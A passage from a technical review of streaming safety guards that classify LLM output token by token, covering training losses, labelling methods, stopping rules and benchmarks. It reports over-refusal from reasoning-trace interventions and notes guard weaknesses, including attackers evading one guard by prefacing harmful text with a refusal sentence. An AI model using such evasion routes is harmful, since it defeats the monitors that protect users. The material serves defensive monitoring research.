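| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% |
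| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% |

Neither method reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals in any model. In Phi-4-Reasoning, each prevented about 14 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts but added about 32 mistaken refusals per 100 harmless ones. The harmless prompts are unusually difficult, so everyday users would see fewer mistaken refusals, but the comparison with the untreated models is still informative.

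The test may be unfair to Progressive Self-Reflection, which Phan and colleagues developed for models that answer directly. Ri and colleagues ran it only on the reasoning trace, with at most four checks 32 tokens apart. Four checks would cover only the first 128 tokens of a trace that can be thousands of tokens long, which could explain why the method had no effect on Qwen3-8B. Their version of SafeRemind also differed from the original. It used sudden drops in entropy to trigger reminders and allowed up to three per prompt.

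In most cases the interventions also made the traces less deliberative. Under both methods, Olmo-3-7B-Think switched between caution and compliance less than half as often as before, and switches that affected its answers fell by at least the same proportion. The inserted text seems to have pushed this model towards refusing from early on, rather than helping it weigh each request.

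## How a classifier is trained to judge an unfinished response

Most safety datasets give each response one label, safe or unsafe, which annotators choose after reading the whole response. But a streaming guard has to classify every prefix. If an unsafe response has 400 tokens, its 399 shorter prefixes have no labels, because the dataset doesn't record where the harm began.

The simplest approach is to train a guard on finished responses and run it on unfinished ones. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to classify complete responses. Its macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) fell from 92.8% on complete responses to 78.6% on growing prefixes. On prefixes, it caught 98% of the harmful responses instead of 92%, but its precision fell from 92% to 68%. A guard trained only on finished responses seems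 to misclassify many harmless unfinished ones as harmful.

### Marking the harmful words

Li and colleagues supplied the missing labels with FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, nearly 13,000 of them harmful. They first tried asking a strong language model to point out the harmful words, and comparing each word's probability under an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model. Neither method gave usable labels, so they labeled words by part of speech instead. A language model judges whether each sentence is harmful, and software then marks the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful. If the model judged "Wait until the guard leaves the shop" harmful, the software would mark "wait", "guard", "leaves" and "shop" but not "until" or "the".

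Their guard, the streaming content monitor, learns from these labels by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. Nearly every guard in this section uses some version of cross-entropy. For a score *p* between 0 and 1 and a label *y* (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe), it is

$$\text{BCE}(p, y) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the label is unsafe and 2.30 if it is safe. The monitor's full loss has three parts:

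$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}$$

The first part is the cross-entropy on the token labels. The second is the cross-entropy on a single verdict for the whole response, $c_{\text{hol}}$, which a separate scorer produces at the last token. The third links that verdict to the token scores $c_t$:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}} \cdot \max_t c_t\right)$$

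If the whole response scores 0.9 but the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score rises to 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.09. The penalty is only 0.01 for the opposite mismatch, a response score of 0.1 with a highest token score of 0.9, so training relies mostly on the token labels to suppress false alarms in safe responses.

After training, Li and colleagues discard the whole-response scorer and run only the token scorer. On a held-out part of FineHarm, the monitor reached a macro F1 of 97.5% with 7 billion parameters and 97.9% with 1.5 billion. Training without the logic term lowered these scores to 96.1% and 92.5%, respectively.

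The labels are the weak point. Ant Group's Sing Team inspected FineHarm by hand for *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) and found substantial noise in its labels. The team also objects to labelling single words at all, since harm usually comes from how words combine. In the example, "guard" and "shop" are harmful only because of the plan around them. Li and colleagues concede that their method may miss such nuances.

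FineHarm's labels also don't fit the task of judging an unfinished response. Once a prefix contains harmful instructions, it stays harmful, but the labels switch back to safe at the next "the". Li and colleagues observe that their monitor stops mainly at nouns and verbs. This may only show that the monitor learned the labelling rule, though they take it as a sign that the monitor attends to harmful actions and their objects.

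### Finding the onset by sampling

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different approach for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which it describes in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The team looks for one boundary in each unsafe response and labels everything after it unsafe. For every prefix $P_i$, several language models write *k* continuations $R_{i,j}$, and a full-response guard judges each completed text. The prefix passes the first test if

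$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{guard flags } P_i \oplus R_{i,j}\right] \ge 0.85$$

where ⊕ joins the two pieces of text. In pilot experiments, the 85% threshold matched human judgments well.

The left-hand side is an estimate of prefix risk, the same quantity that Huang and colleagues sampled for ProbGuard. But a prefix can be risky before it contains anything harmful, because some models will comply with a request whatever the first few words are. The Qwen team therefore adds a second test, in which a large language model reads only the prefix and decides whether it is already unsafe. The boundary is the first token that passes both tests. Although the method samples possible continuations, the resulting guard learns to detect harm already written, whereas ProbGuard and StreamGuard learn to estimate prefix risk.

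Labelling each prefix this way takes a lot of computation. With ten continuations per prefix, a response of 400 tokens would need 4,000 continuations and as many verdicts. Training is simpler. The loss averages the cross-entropy over all the response's tokens and adds a second term for the category of harm wherever the label isn't "safe". The guard has a third label, "controversial", for content that reasonable policies treat differently. An operator can count it as safe or unsafe.

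### Giving every prefix the final label

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in 2025, do not need a boundary. As Lenin and colleagues describe the method, it trains every prefix towards the label of the full response. In its simplest form, for a response of *N* tokens with label *y*, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \text{BCE}(p_t, y)$$

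When every prefix of a training response gets the label of the whole response, the guard learns prefix risk, the probability that a response with that opening ends up unsafe. If a response opens with two harmless paragraphs and then gives a recipe for poison, the harmless paragraphs are labelled unsafe. But similar openings also occur in safe responses, where they are labelled safe. Suppose 100 training responses start with the same ten tokens and 30 of them end up unsafe. The score that minimises the loss at the tenth token is then 0.30. The guard learns this risk from the other responses in the training data instead of from sampled continuations.

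This estimate takes little compute, but it depends heavily on the training data. The 0.30 reflects how often that opening led to harm in the training set, and the rate may be very different for the model that the guard will monitor. Long prefixes almost never repeat word for word, so the guard has to generalise from similar ones. If most harmful prompts in the data come with a harmful response, the guard can lower its loss by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. Lenin and colleagues found this shortcut in their first model.

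Sometimes the best labels a developer has cover only whole responses. For a multilingual version of their guard, Lenin and colleagues used more than a million conversations in 17 languages, all labeled this way. Every unsafe response in that data counts as unsafe from its first token.

### Weighting the tokens

A later system, Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), keeps the response label but gives more weight to the tokens that the guard already considers harmful. The Sing Team describes this method and adapts it for its own probe, SingProbe. In SingProbe's version, the uniform weight 1/*N* gives way to a softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive weights adding up to 1:

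$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \alpha_t\, \text{BCE}(p_t, y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s=1}^{N} e^{\beta p_s/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights concentrate on high scores. The factor β lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are uniform when β is 0.

Take five tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, and set β to 1 and τ to 0.2 for illustration:

| Token | Score | Uniform weight | Softmax weight |
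|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 20% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 20% | 54.6% |

If the response is unsafe, uniform weights give a loss of 1.27, with about 98% of it from the first three tokens, so training would mostly raise the scores of a harmless opening. Softmax weights give a loss of 0.13. The push on a token's score is roughly its weight times the gap between the score and the label, so softmax weights reduce the push on the first token from 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) to about 0.007.

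If the response is safe, the two high scores are false alarms, and the softmax gives them more weight, which raises the loss from 1.15 with uniform weights to 2.62. The same formula therefore penalizes low scores on a harmless opening in an unsafe response only lightly, but penalizes false alarms in a safe response heavily. The size of this effect depends strongly on the temperature. At τ = 1, the five weights range only from 13% to 31%, which is fairly close to uniform.

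At the start of training, however, the scores are close to random. If the guard happens to give a harmless word in an unsafe response the highest score, the softmax concentrates the training on that word and pushes its score higher still. The Sing Team argues that Constitutional Classifiers++ is vulnerable to this because its weights come straight from the logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Logits have no upper limit, so the weights can become very uneven. With logits and a temperature of 1, the last two tokens in the example would get 32% and 67%. SingProbe uses the probabilities and sets β according to how much the guard's scores vary:

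$$\beta = \min\left(1, \frac{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{d}\right)$$

The developer chooses the constant *d*. While all the scores are similar, β stays near 0 and the weights are almost uniform. As the guard's scores for different tokens begin to differ, the softmax increasingly determines the weights.

The Sing Team tested four losses with the same data, classifier design and underlying model, Ant Group's Ling-3.0-flash. One loss came from Kelp, an earlier activation-based guard from Alibaba. The team reproduced the two competing methods itself.

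| Loss | F1, complete responses | AUROC, responses | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 85.4% | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 86.5% | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Kelp | 86.3% | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| SingProbe | 87.3% | 0.989 | 0.948 |

The last column measures how well a guard separates harmful tokens from safe ones, which matters most for streaming. Weighting by confidence clearly improves this separation. SingProbe's additional safeguard against early noise adds little, since SingProbe and Constitutional Classifiers++ differ by only 0.0003 on this measure. The safeguard may account for some of the 0.8-point gain in F1.

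SingProbe's scores also predict whether a response will become unsafe, as expected of a guard trained on final labels. The team took 500 response prefixes that contained nothing harmful, recorded the guard's score at the last token of each, and sampled eight continuations per prefix. About 2% of the continuations were unsafe in the group with the lowest scores, compared with 43% in the group with the highest.

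### Building responses with a known onset

Lenin and colleagues also trained their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, on token labels, but part of its data requires no search for where the harm begins. The first training phase uses 478,532 responses. A judge model quotes the earliest harmful passage, and software locates the quotation in the text. If two judges disagree, the response doesn't count towards the loss. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in this phase contain any safe text before the harm, so the guard gets few examples of a response turning from safe to unsafe.

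The second phase adds 106,043 responses written to fill that gap. About half of the unsafe ones start with a caveat, a refusal or a general overview. A generator writes this safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the onset of harm is exactly where they join. Each safe response has an unsafe twin on the same prompt, from the same generator and with similar vocabulary and length. Relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe twins halved the false positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe.

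In the first phase, the loss weights tokens within 16 positions of the onset five times as heavily as other tokens. For a response of 400 tokens that turns harmful at token 100, those 33 tokens would carry 31% of the total weight instead of 8%. The second phase uses a factor of three because it has many more such transitions.

Training on the new data alone lowered the guard's average F1 on six standard tests from 72.8% after the first phase to 69.1%. Retraining from scratch on both collections gave 70.7%. Averaging the parameters of the first-phase guard and the corrected one raised F1 to 83.6% in the released version. The corrected guard had become better at judging responses, but its scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated safe responses from unsafe ones. Averaging restored the spread but made the guard somewhat less able to catch harm that begins partway through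 a response.

The 83.6% probably overstates the guard's performance somewhat. Lenin and colleagues designed the second-phase data around the first guard's mistakes, including its mistakes on those same six tests. They screened out copies and near-copies of the test items, but still trained the guard on the kinds of cases that the first guard got wrong in the tests. With constructed onsets, a guard could also learn to recognise the join between two separately written pieces, which real responses don't have.

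HaloGuard 2.0 was trained only on final answers, which also limits its use against self-jailbreaking. Lenin and colleagues warn that final answers differ from a reasoning trace that discusses a harmful request for several hundred tokens before declining it. A guard meant to classify reasoning traces needs to be trained, or at least tested, on them. The Qwen team tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on responses that included the model's reasoning, and it scored an F1 of 81% to 85%.

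### Doing without token labels

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that token labels are unnecessary, because a guard that classifies whole responses well must already detect signs of danger as it processes the text. They extract these signs with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as violence.

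To find the useful ones, they take whole responses with ordinary safe and unsafe labels and record the highest value that each feature *j* reaches in each response. They then score the feature by how far apart the two groups are:

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. A feature that averages 2.0 in unsafe responses and 0.5 in safe ones, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, gets a score of 1. The guard keeps the best features, typically 32. At each new token it multiplies the current value of each feature, $v_j$, by that feature's score and adds up the results:

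$$c_t = \sum_{j} s_j\, v_j(y_t)$$

NExT-Guard, which uses no token labels, had an average F1 of 84.3% on three response tests, compared with 77.0% for the best streaming guard trained with them. The whole advantage comes from SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and the other guard 63.7%. It did worse on BeaverTails, with 81.2% against 84.6%, and the two were level on Aegis 2.0. These results show that a guard can work well without token labels, but not that guards generally work better without them.

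SIREN, introduced in *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is also trained only on labels for whole texts. It averages a model's activations over the text and trains a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero. The neurons that keep large weights feed into a small network, and layers whose probes did well are given more weight. For a model with 4 billion parameters, SIREN trains only 14 million parameters. To judge an unfinished response, it averages the activations over the tokens written so far.

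SIREN detected harm better than Qwen3Guard-Stream at every point Jiao and colleagues checked on a set of reasoning traces that SIREN hadn't trained on. But averaging may be slow to reveal a late turn towards harm, because 30 harmful tokens that follow 300 safe ones make up only 9% of the average. The probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran on reasoning traces avoided this dilution by keeping the highest values instead.

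### Whose activations, and at what cost

Some guards that read text also classify activations, so the usual distinction between the two kinds is a little misleading. HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard-Stream read the chat model's output as text with their own language model, then apply a classifier to that model's activations. NExT-Guard works the same way, taking its features from a separate guard model. SingProbe uses the activations that the chat model has already computed while writing. Whether a guard uses its own model's activations or the chat model's affects its compute use and portability more than its training method does.

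A guard with its own language model has to process every token a second time. How much computation this takes depends on whether the guard can reuse its earlier computation. The Qwen team compared its streaming guard with a full-response guard that starts again from the beginning every 32 tokens. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the full-response guard would read 16,896 tokens in total, more than 16 times as many as the streaming guard, which reads each token once.

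Lenin and colleagues measured HaloGuard 2.0, which has 0.8 billion parameters, on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Checking one token took 22.2 milliseconds for a single response. Checking one token in each of 64 responses at once took 23.7 milliseconds, or 0.37 milliseconds per token. The guard can check one token while the chat model writes the next, so users notice a delay only if the guard is slower than the chat model, though the operator still pays for the hardware. Li and colleagues' largest monitor took 1.22 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.25 for a chat model of the same size. This monitor would hardly delay the answer, but it would need about as much computation as the chat model.

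SingProbe adds much less delay. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and responses of 1,024, it lengthened the time between tokens by less than 0.5%, whether the system was serving one request or 32. When it also ran while the model processed the prompt, the first token arrived about 1% to 2% later.

A guard of this kind works with only one model, so the Sing Team had to train a separate version for each of the 29 models it supports. It also needs the model's activations, which customers can't access through a company's interface. The guard's quality depends on the model it is attached to. In a comparison of four detectors on two Ling models' responses to safety tests, the larger model's guard had the best average F1 (65%), while the smaller model's guard had the worst (47%). The smaller model also produced more unsafe responses. The reference labels came from a majority vote of the other detectors,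 so these figures measure agreement with those detectors more than accuracy.

A guard that reads text can move from one chat model to another without retraining, although a forecaster's scores may then be less accurate.

### From scores to a stop

The operator must set a rule for when a series of scores stops the response. NExT-Guard stops it as soon as one score passes a threshold. Qwen3Guard-Stream stops it after classifying two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd score has no effect. The streaming content monitor counts harmful tokens and stops at the *k*th, even if they are far apart. HaloGuard 2.0 combines a high threshold for a single token with a lower one for two in a row, and its multilingual version requires three in a row.

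Suppose a guard gives the first seven tokens of a response the scores 0.10, 0.82, 0.30, 0.65, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.98. With a common threshold of 0.70 for the first three rules, they would act as follows:

| Rule | Stops at token |
|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.70 | 2 |
| Two scores of at least 0.70, anywhere | 5 |
| Two in a row of at least 0.70 | 6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0: one of at least 0.975, or two in a row of at least 0.70 | 6 |
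| HaloGuard 2.0, multilingual: three in a row of at least 0.675 | 7 |

The simplest rule stops at the isolated 0.82, which may be a false alarm. HaloGuard's rule continues past it and stops at the sixth token, because 0.74 and 0.78 are both above 0.70. Its high threshold makes no difference here, but it would in a harmful two-token response with scores of 0.40 and 0.98. HaloGuard's English rule would catch that response at the second token, while a rule that needs two high scores would miss it. Lenin and colleagues point out that such misses hardly affect benchmark results, because very short harmful responses are rare in the tests.

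If a monitor judges a response unsafe once *k* tokens have been flagged, long safe responses are more likely to be misjudged than short ones. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of the tokens in safe text will flag four tokens on average in a 400-token response and 16 in a 1,600-token response. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small *k* for products aimed at children and a larger one for customer service.

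Any rule that waits for more evidence also lets more text through. If operators can't accept this for the most dangerous subjects, Lenin and colleagues advise them to hold back a short stretch of output before displaying it.

An operator can't simply copy a threshold from one guard to another. A score of 0.70 from a well-calibrated forecaster means a 70% chance that the response will be unsafe, while the same score from HaloGuard 2.0 is its confidence that the harm has already begun. Even the two versions of HaloGuard need separate settings, because the English one misses harmful responses more often than it wrongly flags safe ones, and the multilingual one does the opposite.

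## How early the signal appears, and whether it comes from the response or the prompt

A stopping rule can act early only if the guard's scores rise early. In several tests, guards identified most of the harmful responses from the first third of the text or less. But a guard could achieve much of this by judging the prompt, in which case it would add little to an ordinary prompt guard.

### Results from unfinished responses

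Mishra and colleagues looked for an early signal in guards trained only on complete responses. They fine-tuned five existing classifiers on about 30,000 of their prompt-response pairs. Two were small detectors of malicious prompts (ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2), two were safety guards that also read responses (Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard), and the fifth was a small decision model called LAYA. They then tested each guard on the first 0% to 100% of the tokens in 6,998 test responses, in steps of 10%. About 3.6% of these responses are harmful, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

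After 30% of the response, the guards reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they achieved on the full text. Llama Guard improved the most, from 0.05 on the prompt alone to 0.78 at 30% and 0.885 at the end. The other four made most of their gains within the first 10%, but they also started much higher:

| Guard | AUPRC, prompt only | AUPRC, full response | Prompt-only score as a share of the full score |
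|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 65% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 71% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 55% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 6% |

Four of the guards therefore reached more than half of their final score before the response began. The prompt may be even more informative than the table shows, because Mishra and colleagues didn't train any guard on prompts alone.

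Still, seeing the response clearly helps. The precision of these four guards, meaning the share of their alarms that were correct, rose from 46–49% with only the prompt to 58–64% with the full response. Llama Guard reached a precision of 75% and a recall of 88%, so it caught about 218 of the 249 harmful test responses and wrongly flagged about 73 of the 6,749 safe ones. Even before fine-tuning, adding the response raised WildGuard's AUPRC from 0.04 to 0.62.

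Llama Guard's jump from 0.05 is harder to interpret. The other guards did far better with the same prompts, so the prompts contain useful information. Mishra and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard relies more on the response because its developers built it to judge the prompt and response together. Without a response, it flagged almost every pair at the threshold chosen for full responses, so it may just handle an empty response badly.

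Li and colleagues trained their streaming content monitor specifically for unfinished text and report a macro F1 above 95% after an average of 18% of the tokens. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. Stopping early cost little accuracy:

| Size of guard | Macro F1, streaming monitor | Macro F1, ordinary guard on complete responses |
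|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 92.8% |

The 18% is the average stopping point for harmful responses only. To clear a safe response, the monitor has to process it to the end, because it might still flag enough later tokens to trigger a stop. The F1 scores therefore measure the monitor's final verdicts, not its accuracy after the first 18% of every response.

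### What a percentage of the response hides

As with a reasoning trace, a live guard can't detect when 30% of a response has passed. Cutting responses at 30% also gives the guard far more text from a long harmful response than from a short refusal, such as 240 tokens from 800 tokens of instructions but only 12 from a 40-token refusal.

It also reveals something about the length of the full response, since a 240-token excerpt can't come from a 40-token refusal. In FineHarm, the dataset behind the streaming content monitor, harmful responses average 416 words, compared with 163 for safe responses to harmful prompts. The guards that Mishra and colleagues tested may not have used this clue, because they were trained on complete responses. Still, cutting every response after the same number of tokens would be fairer. *SentGuard* counts sentences, which a live system can also do, and reports that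 its guard detected harm after fewer sentences than the guards it was compared with.

Refusals are another reason for caution, because models usually refuse in their first few words. About 97% of the harmful responses in the corpus that Mishra and colleagues built also answered malicious prompts. A guard could therefore do well by checking whether the prompt looks malicious and whether the response opens with a refusal. That would be useful in practice, but it wouldn't help with a response that opens safely and turns harmful later. Lenin and colleagues report that attackers could evade an earlier version of their guard by putting one refusal sentence before a harmful response. Self-jailbreaking can produce the same pattern, as in Yong and Bach's white supremacy example, where a disclaimer came before the instructions.

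The monitor that Li and colleagues trained may handle such turns better. They describe a response that condemns poaching and then uses "However" to introduce a guide for people determined to do it anyway. According to their analysis, the monitor responds to transitions like this one.

It is also unclear whether the early results apply to reasoning traces. All seven models in the study by Mishra and colleagues answer without writing a trace first. A trace often begins with the same few words whether the model will comply or refuse, so a guard that reads text may have to wait longer for a useful clue.

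An early alarm can still come after the harm has begun. In FineHarm, about a third of the words in harmful responses are harmful, and they are spread fairly evenly throughout. The monitor's main setting stops a response at the fourth flagged token. At that density, four harmful words would appear within about a dozen words, or 3% of an average harmful response, while the 18% mark is about 75 words in. The comparison is rough, because harm starts later in some responses than in others, but it suggests that the monitor often stops a response after some harmful text has appeared, which limits the harm but doesn't prevent it.

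The prefix sweep includes only about 249 harmful test responses, although the full corpus has 41,944 pairs. With that sample, the 95% confidence interval for Llama Guard's AUPRC runs from 0.84 to 0.93. The intervals for the other four guards overlap, so Mishra and colleagues don't rank them. The harmful responses also cluster by prompt, because seven models answered each one. Across the corpus, a prompt that drew any harmful response drew three on average, so the 249 test responses probably come from only about 80 prompts. This makes them less informative than 249 unrelated responses.

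Mishra and colleagues also never ran a complete monitor, in which a guard has to stop the response or let it continue at each checkpoint. They therefore can't say how many safe responses it would stop, how many harmful ones it would miss, or how much harmful text users would see first. Llama Guard, for example, would stop almost everything if an operator applied the full-response threshold to empty responses, even though it ranks responses well later on. A working monitor would probably need a separate threshold for each checkpoint.

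### When a guard judges the prompt

In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful responses answer harmful prompts. A guard that ignored the response and flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses with a precision of 67.5%, for a macro F1 of about 78%. The streaming content monitor scores far higher, so it must use the response as well.

By contrast, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter guard that Li and colleagues ran on growing prefixes scored almost exactly the same as the imaginary guard, with 98% recall, 68% precision and a macro F1 of 78.6%. The two guards might not flag the same responses, but these scores provide no evidence that reading the response helped the 7-billion-parameter guard. The 1.5-billion-parameter version did better, with 78.9% precision at a similar recall.

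Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut directly with 332 matched pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two responses, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. A guard gets a pair right if it fires on the harmful response and stays silent on the safe one. Since the prompt is the same, only the response can tell the guard which is which. Their base guard, which they had trained on conventional data, did poorly:

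| The guard fired on | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful response only | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both responses | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither response | 134 | 40.4% |
| The safe response only | 0 | 0% |

The guard gave both responses the same verdict in 86% of the pairs. Overall, it flagged about 60% of the harmful responses and 46% of the safe ones. When it flagged a harmful response, the first flag came a median of 40 tokens before the onset.

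The response influenced some of the guard's verdicts. A guard that read only the prompt would treat both responses in a pair alike every time, but this one told them apart in 46 pairs and was right each time, which by chance would be as unlikely as getting 46 heads in a row. Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard that read the responses would sometimes get a pair backwards, so the absence of such errors shows that this one was judging the prompt. That doesn't quite follow, because a guard that judged only the prompt would get no pairs right either. The evidence that the guard took the shortcut of judging the prompt is instead the 286 pairs in which it treated a safe and a harmful response the same way.

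The training data probably explain the shortcut. In the guard's first training corpus, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could classify a response from the prompt and the opening words and would rarely lose accuracy by keeping that verdict. Lenin and colleagues consider this pattern natural for harmful responses from compliant models, which tend to start answering at once. Other guards may have learned from similar data, since *SingProbe Technical Report* finds the same bias towards early harm in existing safety datasets.

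The shortcut also showed up on standard tests. An intermediate version of the guard raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens. At the first token, it gave an average score of 0.59 to safe responses it would go on to flag and 0.24 to other safe responses. One token contains little information, so most of this difference must come from the prompt.

A high score on matched pairs is less convincing than a low one, because a guard can score well by relying on other shortcuts. In an early attempt to correct the guard, Lenin and colleagues used different models to write the safe and harmful responses in the training pairs. The guard's score on the 332 test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six standard tests improved by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. The test pairs also came from the same pipeline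 as the corrective training data, which favours guards trained on that data.

### A benchmark in which harm can start late

The Sing Team built SingStreamBench to test whether guards stay silent until harm begins and then react quickly. The team started with prompts and responses from existing datasets and kept only those whose labels three large language models unanimously confirmed. It then arranged the original and modified examples in six tiers:

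| Tier | Prompt | Response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | Whether a harmful prompt alone sets off the guard |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening with a safe continuation | Whether an opening that could lead to harm sets off the guard |
| 3 | Original | Added background or disclaimer, then the harmful response | Whether a safe opening delays detection |
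| 4 | Background text, then the original prompt | Original harmful response | Whether a more complicated prompt confuses the guard |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Safe text, then a harmful answer | Whether the guard copes with a complicated prompt and late harm together |

To find the onset, the language model Kimi-K2.6 goes through each response one sentence at a time and labels all the text so far as safe or unsafe. The onset is the start of the first sentence that makes the text unsafe. This avoids the problems of FineHarm's word-by-word labels. The core version of the benchmark has 210 hand-checked examples, and the full version has 2,428.

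The next table compares four guards by AUROC. The response column shows how well each guard separates harmful responses from safe ones, using the highest score in each response. The token columns show the same for individual tokens. The results for Kelp and Constitutional Classifiers++ come from the Sing Team's reproductions.

| Guard | Responses, SingStreamBench | Tokens, SingStreamBench | Tokens, full version | Tokens, FineHarm |
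|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4 billion parameters | 0.967 | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.954 |
| Kelp | 0.994 | 0.909 | 0.898 | 0.951 |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.988 | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| SingProbe | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

The four guards score almost the same on FineHarm's tokens but differ by up to 0.08 on SingStreamBench's. Kelp scores highest on whole responses but well below SingProbe on tokens. A guard can therefore be very good at recognising harmful responses but much worse at finding where the harm starts.

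A guard can score well even at the token level without detecting where harm begins. Suppose a guard gives every token in a harmful response the same high score and every token in a safe response the same low score. If a quarter of all safe tokens are in the openings of harmful responses, those tokens tie with the harmful ones, and the guard ranks the rest correctly. Its AUROC would be 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.875, which is close to Qwen3Guard-Stream's scores. Qwen3Guard-Stream may not work this way, but 0.87 is weaker evidence of good timing than it seems.

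The main results combine all six tiers, so they don't show how often a guard fired on the refusals in Tier 1, which would be the most direct sign that it was judging the prompt. The comparison may also favour SingProbe over Qwen3Guard-Stream, because Kimi-K2.6 labelled the onsets in the benchmark and also helped label SingProbe's training data. Kelp and Constitutional Classifiers++ were trained on the same data as SingProbe in this test, so the comparison with them is fairer.

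### Is an early alarm a mistake?

Fang and colleagues compared when guards first raised an alarm with when human annotators judged the harm to begin. Annotators marked the tokens with explicitly harmful content in 300 responses where the harm was easy to locate, and the first marked token counted as the onset. The team recorded where each guard first fired as a fraction of the response's length. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor tended to fire earlier than the annotated onsets, while the alarms from the team's own NExT-Guard closely followed the distribution of onsets.

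They blame the early alarms on guards that overreact to keywords. In some of their examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly raised an alarm even when it received the response without the prompt, so a harmful prompt can't be the only cause of premature alarms. *FreoStream* also describes streaming guards as prone to blocking sensitive but harmless content.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Fang and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals. The comparison shows only the overall distribution of alarms, so a guard that fired too early on half of the responses and too late on the rest could still appear well timed. An operator can also make any guard fire later by raising its threshold, so the results depend partly on the settings. Finally, the team chose responses with obvious harm, which is easier to time than a gradual drift.

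These responses did contain harmful text, so an alarm before the onset would have kept all of it from the user, while an alarm exactly at the onset might let the first harmful words through. A lead of 40 tokens could be a success for a forecasting guard such as the one in *Predict, Don't React*.

A matched-pair test can even penalise a guard that forecasts well. Suppose a model writes something harmful 70% of the time after a certain opening. A guard that forecasts this correctly might stop every response with that opening, including the 30% that would have ended safely. If a matched pair contains one harmful and one safe response with that opening, the guard stops both and fails the test.

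But this defence works only if the prefix risk is high when the guard fires. In Mishra and colleagues' corpus, malicious prompts drew a harmful response 6.7% of the time, so a guard that fired on every malicious prompt would predict harmful responses poorly for those seven models. The same alarms would be easier to justify for a weakly protected model, such as the Llama model that gave harmful responses to nearly half of the CatQA questions.

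The defence also applies poorly to the base guard that failed the matched-pair test. Lenin and colleagues had trained it to label text before the onset as safe, so its early alarms were errors by that standard. The alarms might still have been accurate forecasts by accident, but the test can't show this. Half of its responses are harmful by design, so it can't measure how often a particular model would have continued harmfully.

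### Separating a forecast from a judgment of the prompt

Two experiments with SingProbe nearly settle the question. In one, the test with 500 harmless prefixes, the share of unsafe continuations rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 43% in the highest. The prefixes contained no harmful content, so SingProbe was not detecting harm already written.

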